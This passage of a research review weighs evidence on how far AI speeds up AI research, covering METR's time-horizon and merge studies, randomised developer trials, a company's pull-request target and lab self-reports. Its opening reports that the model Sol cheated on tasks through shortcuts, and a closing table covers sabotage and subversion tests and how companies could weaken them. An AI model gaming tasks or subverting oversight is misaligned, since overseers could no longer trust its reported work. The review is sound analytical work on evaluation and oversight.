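| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none reported |

Counting the attempts as failures makes sense if you want to know how often Sol does what it is asked. But it may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks, so the remaining results give little information about where the curve crosses 50%, and the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

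METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and would not fully automate AI research, but it based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. For this model, METR had to supplement the time horizon with the kind of evidence that the measure was meant to improve on. METR also thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so new instructions could change the measured time horizon even if the model stayed the same. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

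### Passing tests and getting code accepted

METR's tasks and most coding benchmarks use automatic scoring. In real software projects, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project, reject it or ask for improvements.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 pull requests by AI agents without telling them who had written the code. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted, for instance, would score 50%.

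After this adjustment, the automatic scores were still 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, so a comparison based only on tests would overstate its performance relative to theirs.

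The automatic scores were clearly too high, but the evidence that they also rose too fast is weaker. They rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 20. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year and was far from statistically significant. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones.

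The agents had one attempt at each task and couldn't respond to comments, which human programmers normally do, so METR doesn't claim they were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any code that failed the tests. But in a small check of 27 tasks, it found one where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

METR had made a smaller comparison in 2025, with 18 tasks, one model and its own staff as reviewers. The human solutions to those tasks averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's preliminary finding that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a change right but left out documentation and important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Someone would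 have to finish the work, which reduces the time the agent saves.

### METR's randomised trials

Becker and colleagues measured the time directly. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed tasks they wanted to do anyway. For each task, the researchers decided at random, with even odds, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In total, the programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

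Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and experts in machine learning a 38% cut.

The programmers chose their tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting a task in two or writing more code. When AI was allowed, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected the task to take. The tasks also took 19% longer with AI, so this was roughly 24% more lines per hour worked. A study that measured productivity by lines of code would have found a gain.

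Screen recordings and interviews suggested some causes. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects very well, and the projects were old and large, averaging over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a lot.

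The models in that trial are now old. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original programmers took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI shortens 60% of a programmer's tasks by 5% and the rest by 50%. The average saving is 23%, but if the programmer keeps the tasks with the 50% saving out of the trial, the researchers will measure 5%. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent was running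 found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

The second trial suggests that the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to how newer tools affect speed, but it doesn't show how much AI now helps.

### Speed and value

As trials become harder to run, researchers may rely more on surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

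A researcher can accurately report both a large speedup from AI and a much smaller gain in the value of her work. Suppose she spends 40 hours a week on essential analysis, and AI cuts that to 27. She uses the remaining 13 hours to build interactive charts with AI that would have taken 80 hours by hand. She has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, a threefold speedup. But if the charts are worth only as much to the project as 10 hours of analysis, the value of her week has risen by a quarter.

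Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions about value. It could inspect published work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was far from random.

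### When a company set a target for code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that turned a proxy into a target. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

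Pull requests per active developer at the company more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of the increase was due to AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026.

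That number is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The same approach gave an average gain of 22% over all the months after adoption. Two other methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started, gave 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

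The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas Goodhart's law would predict that developers met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than pull requests as a whole, and longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make deliberate gaming unlikely. But larger pull requests don't prove that developers accomplished more, because AI tools tend to produce more code for the same job, as Becker et al.'s trial showed. He et al. also couldn't tell whether the extra bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

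Campbell's law fits this case better because it is about what the measure leaves out. Pull requests at the company tripled, while the number of human reviewers rose by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. If the tripling and these percentages cover the same months, about nine times as many pull requests went through without human review as before. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reversals would not reveal code that works today and is hard to maintain later.

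The company also paid more for each pull request. Monthly spending on Claude Code, one of its AI tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones the increase was 12% and not statistically significant. This may partly explain why the study didn't find the slowdown that Becker and colleagues did, since their programmers worked on projects that were ten years old on average. The company's developers also had newer models, and the study counted finished pull requests, while Becker and colleagues timed tasks chosen in advance.

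Epoch AI has tried to measure output in estimated hours of work, which splitting a change into several pull requests would increase only slightly. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce, without AI, each of 7,524 merged pull requests from the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A small but growing share of contributors' days produced work estimated at more than 24 hours. A needlessly long solution could still raise the estimate, and the estimate doesn't measure whether anyone needed the result.

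### The bottleneck arithmetic

Even if all the extra code is useful, it speeds up research only as far as coding was holding research up. If coding takes a share f of research time and becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose coding takes up 30% of the time in a research project and becomes five times as fast. Coding then takes 6% of the original time and the other work still takes 70%, so the project takes 76% as long as before. Research is then about 1.3 times as fast.

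| Coding's share of research time | Coding 2 times as fast | Coding 5 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10 |

If coding takes 30% of research time, no improvement in coding alone can double the speed of research. Even with coding five times as fast, the remaining work would have to become about 1.6 times as fast to reach that doubling. Coding would by then take only 6% of the original total research time, so doubling its speed again would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.32 to 1.37 times. Coding scores could therefore keep rising steeply while the speed of research hardly changed.

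Extra code can also slow down the other steps. If reviewing takes 10% of research time and AI doubles that time, the speed-up in the first example falls from 1.3 to less than 1.2. The load on reviewers did double in He and colleagues' company.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work one step after another, but they probably won't. When code is easy to produce, they can run experiments that weren't worth the effort before, or let agents program while they think about something else. Either change would raise the gain above 1.3. A shortage of chips would limit the gain, since more experiments need more computing time.

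Chan and colleagues point out that a bottleneck can also hide how close a large acceleration is. AI might do nearly all the work but still need people for one job, such as setting the direction of research. Measures of automation would then be high while progress stayed slow. If AI took over that last job, the measures would barely move, but progress could speed up enormously. By the formula, raising the share of work done in no time from 90% to 99% raises the speed-up from 10 to 100.

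### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Chan and colleagues had cited 50% for Google, from a report on the last quarter of 2025.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much the total has grown. Suppose a company's engineers used to write 100,000 lines a month, and AI now writes 75% of the code. The total may still be 100,000 lines, with people writing 25,000. Or people may still write 100,000 lines while AI adds 300,000. Neither the share nor the total shows whether research findings come any sooner.

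Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a closer measure of research. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that rates how much of a piece of work AI does. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, and that AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90%. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result.

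This index can also rise without research getting faster. For example, a laboratory might have 100 tasks, of which AI leads ten. Because small jobs take little effort with AI, staff give it 22 more that they would previously have skipped. AI now leads 32 of 122 tasks, or 26%, though the original 100 go no faster. A count weighted by importance would rise less, but someone would have to judge how important each task is.

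OpenAI publishes figures on how productive its contributors are, how quickly they run experiments, how much they use coding agents, and how often agents succeed or need help on tasks of different lengths. Experiment speed is probably the most relevant to research because it includes more of the process than coding does, but it doesn't measure what people learn from the experiments.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that AI's ability to build the next generation of AI has driven faster progress, and that this "is starting to happen across the industry". The index is consistent with that claim but can't establish it, which would require measuring how fast AI is improving and estimating how fast it would have improved without AI's help.

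Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. Bodkin and colleagues found signs of this in leading open-source AI projects, where output has grown and human reviewers write fewer comments per line of code. They propose that independent auditors question researchers about their own projects, and that work stop until someone can explain it. This proposal gives them a reason to stress the problem, but their finding agrees with He and colleagues' much more detailed records.

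### Do results lag, and do tests understate ability?

The results so far are modest, but people who expect AI to speed up research soon can reasonably reply that organisations need time to learn how to use new tools. In He and colleagues' study, adopting AI led to an increase of about 50% after three months and nearly 100% after nine, though these figures come from an estimate that ran higher than their preferred one. A study that stopped after three months would have missed about half of the increase. Findings take longer to appear than pull requests, so measures of research should lag even further behind.

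Tests can also understate what models can do. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found tests that reject correct solutions. The agents in METR's merge study couldn't revise their work. METR usually gives a model no credit for a task on which it cheated, even if it could have solved the task honestly.

The case for a lag is strongest for tool use, where He and colleagues observed the gain build up. A lag is a weaker explanation for disappointing results in general, because someone could always say that the gains will come later. The claim would be easier to check if its supporters said when the gains should appear and in which measure. Errors that understate ability also aren't enough by themselves to support a forecast of faster research. Even if a coding score should have been 90% instead of 80%, coding is only part of the work of AI research.

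### Which of the fourteen metrics could a company game?

A company would collect most of the data for Chan and colleagues' fourteen metrics itself, and it might want to look more or less automated than it is. The table lists each metric with one way to shift it without a matching change in what it is meant to measure. Several of these ways follow from limitations that Chan and colleagues mention.

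| Metric | How a company could shift it |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Train on similar tasks, or publish only good results |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Choose tasks or people that favour one group |
| Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | Use sabotage that is easy to spot |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Train the model on the tests |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Prepare the model for that test |
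| Staff surveys on productivity | Ask about speed instead of value |
| AI's role in major decisions | Describe AI's advice as background analysis |
| How researchers spend their time | Relabel checking AI's work as ordinary research |
| Defects in AI's output | Look for defects less carefully |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Define subversion narrowly, or monitor less |
| Number and performance of researchers | Change job titles, or judge performance by amount of code |
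| How the company uses its compute | Classify internal use as product use |
| Compute's share of research spending | Move costs between accounts |
| What AI may do without approval | Require approvals that staff always give |

The counts of defects and subversion attempts create the worst incentive, because a company can lower both by checking less, for example by letting reviewers approve everything without comment. Chan and colleagues propose recording how much review each piece of work received alongside its defects, which would expose this if the records distinguished a careful review from a quick approval.

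The list of permissions has a similar weakness. At He and colleagues' company, about half of all pull requests were approved by a human without a written comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully, but a rule requiring human approval doesn't measure how many did.

Spending and compute are harder to misreport, because companies already track both closely for planning, and tax rules define research spending. Randomised trials protect best against gaming if outsiders choose the tasks and participants, as METR's first trial shows, but its second shows how hard such trials have become to run.
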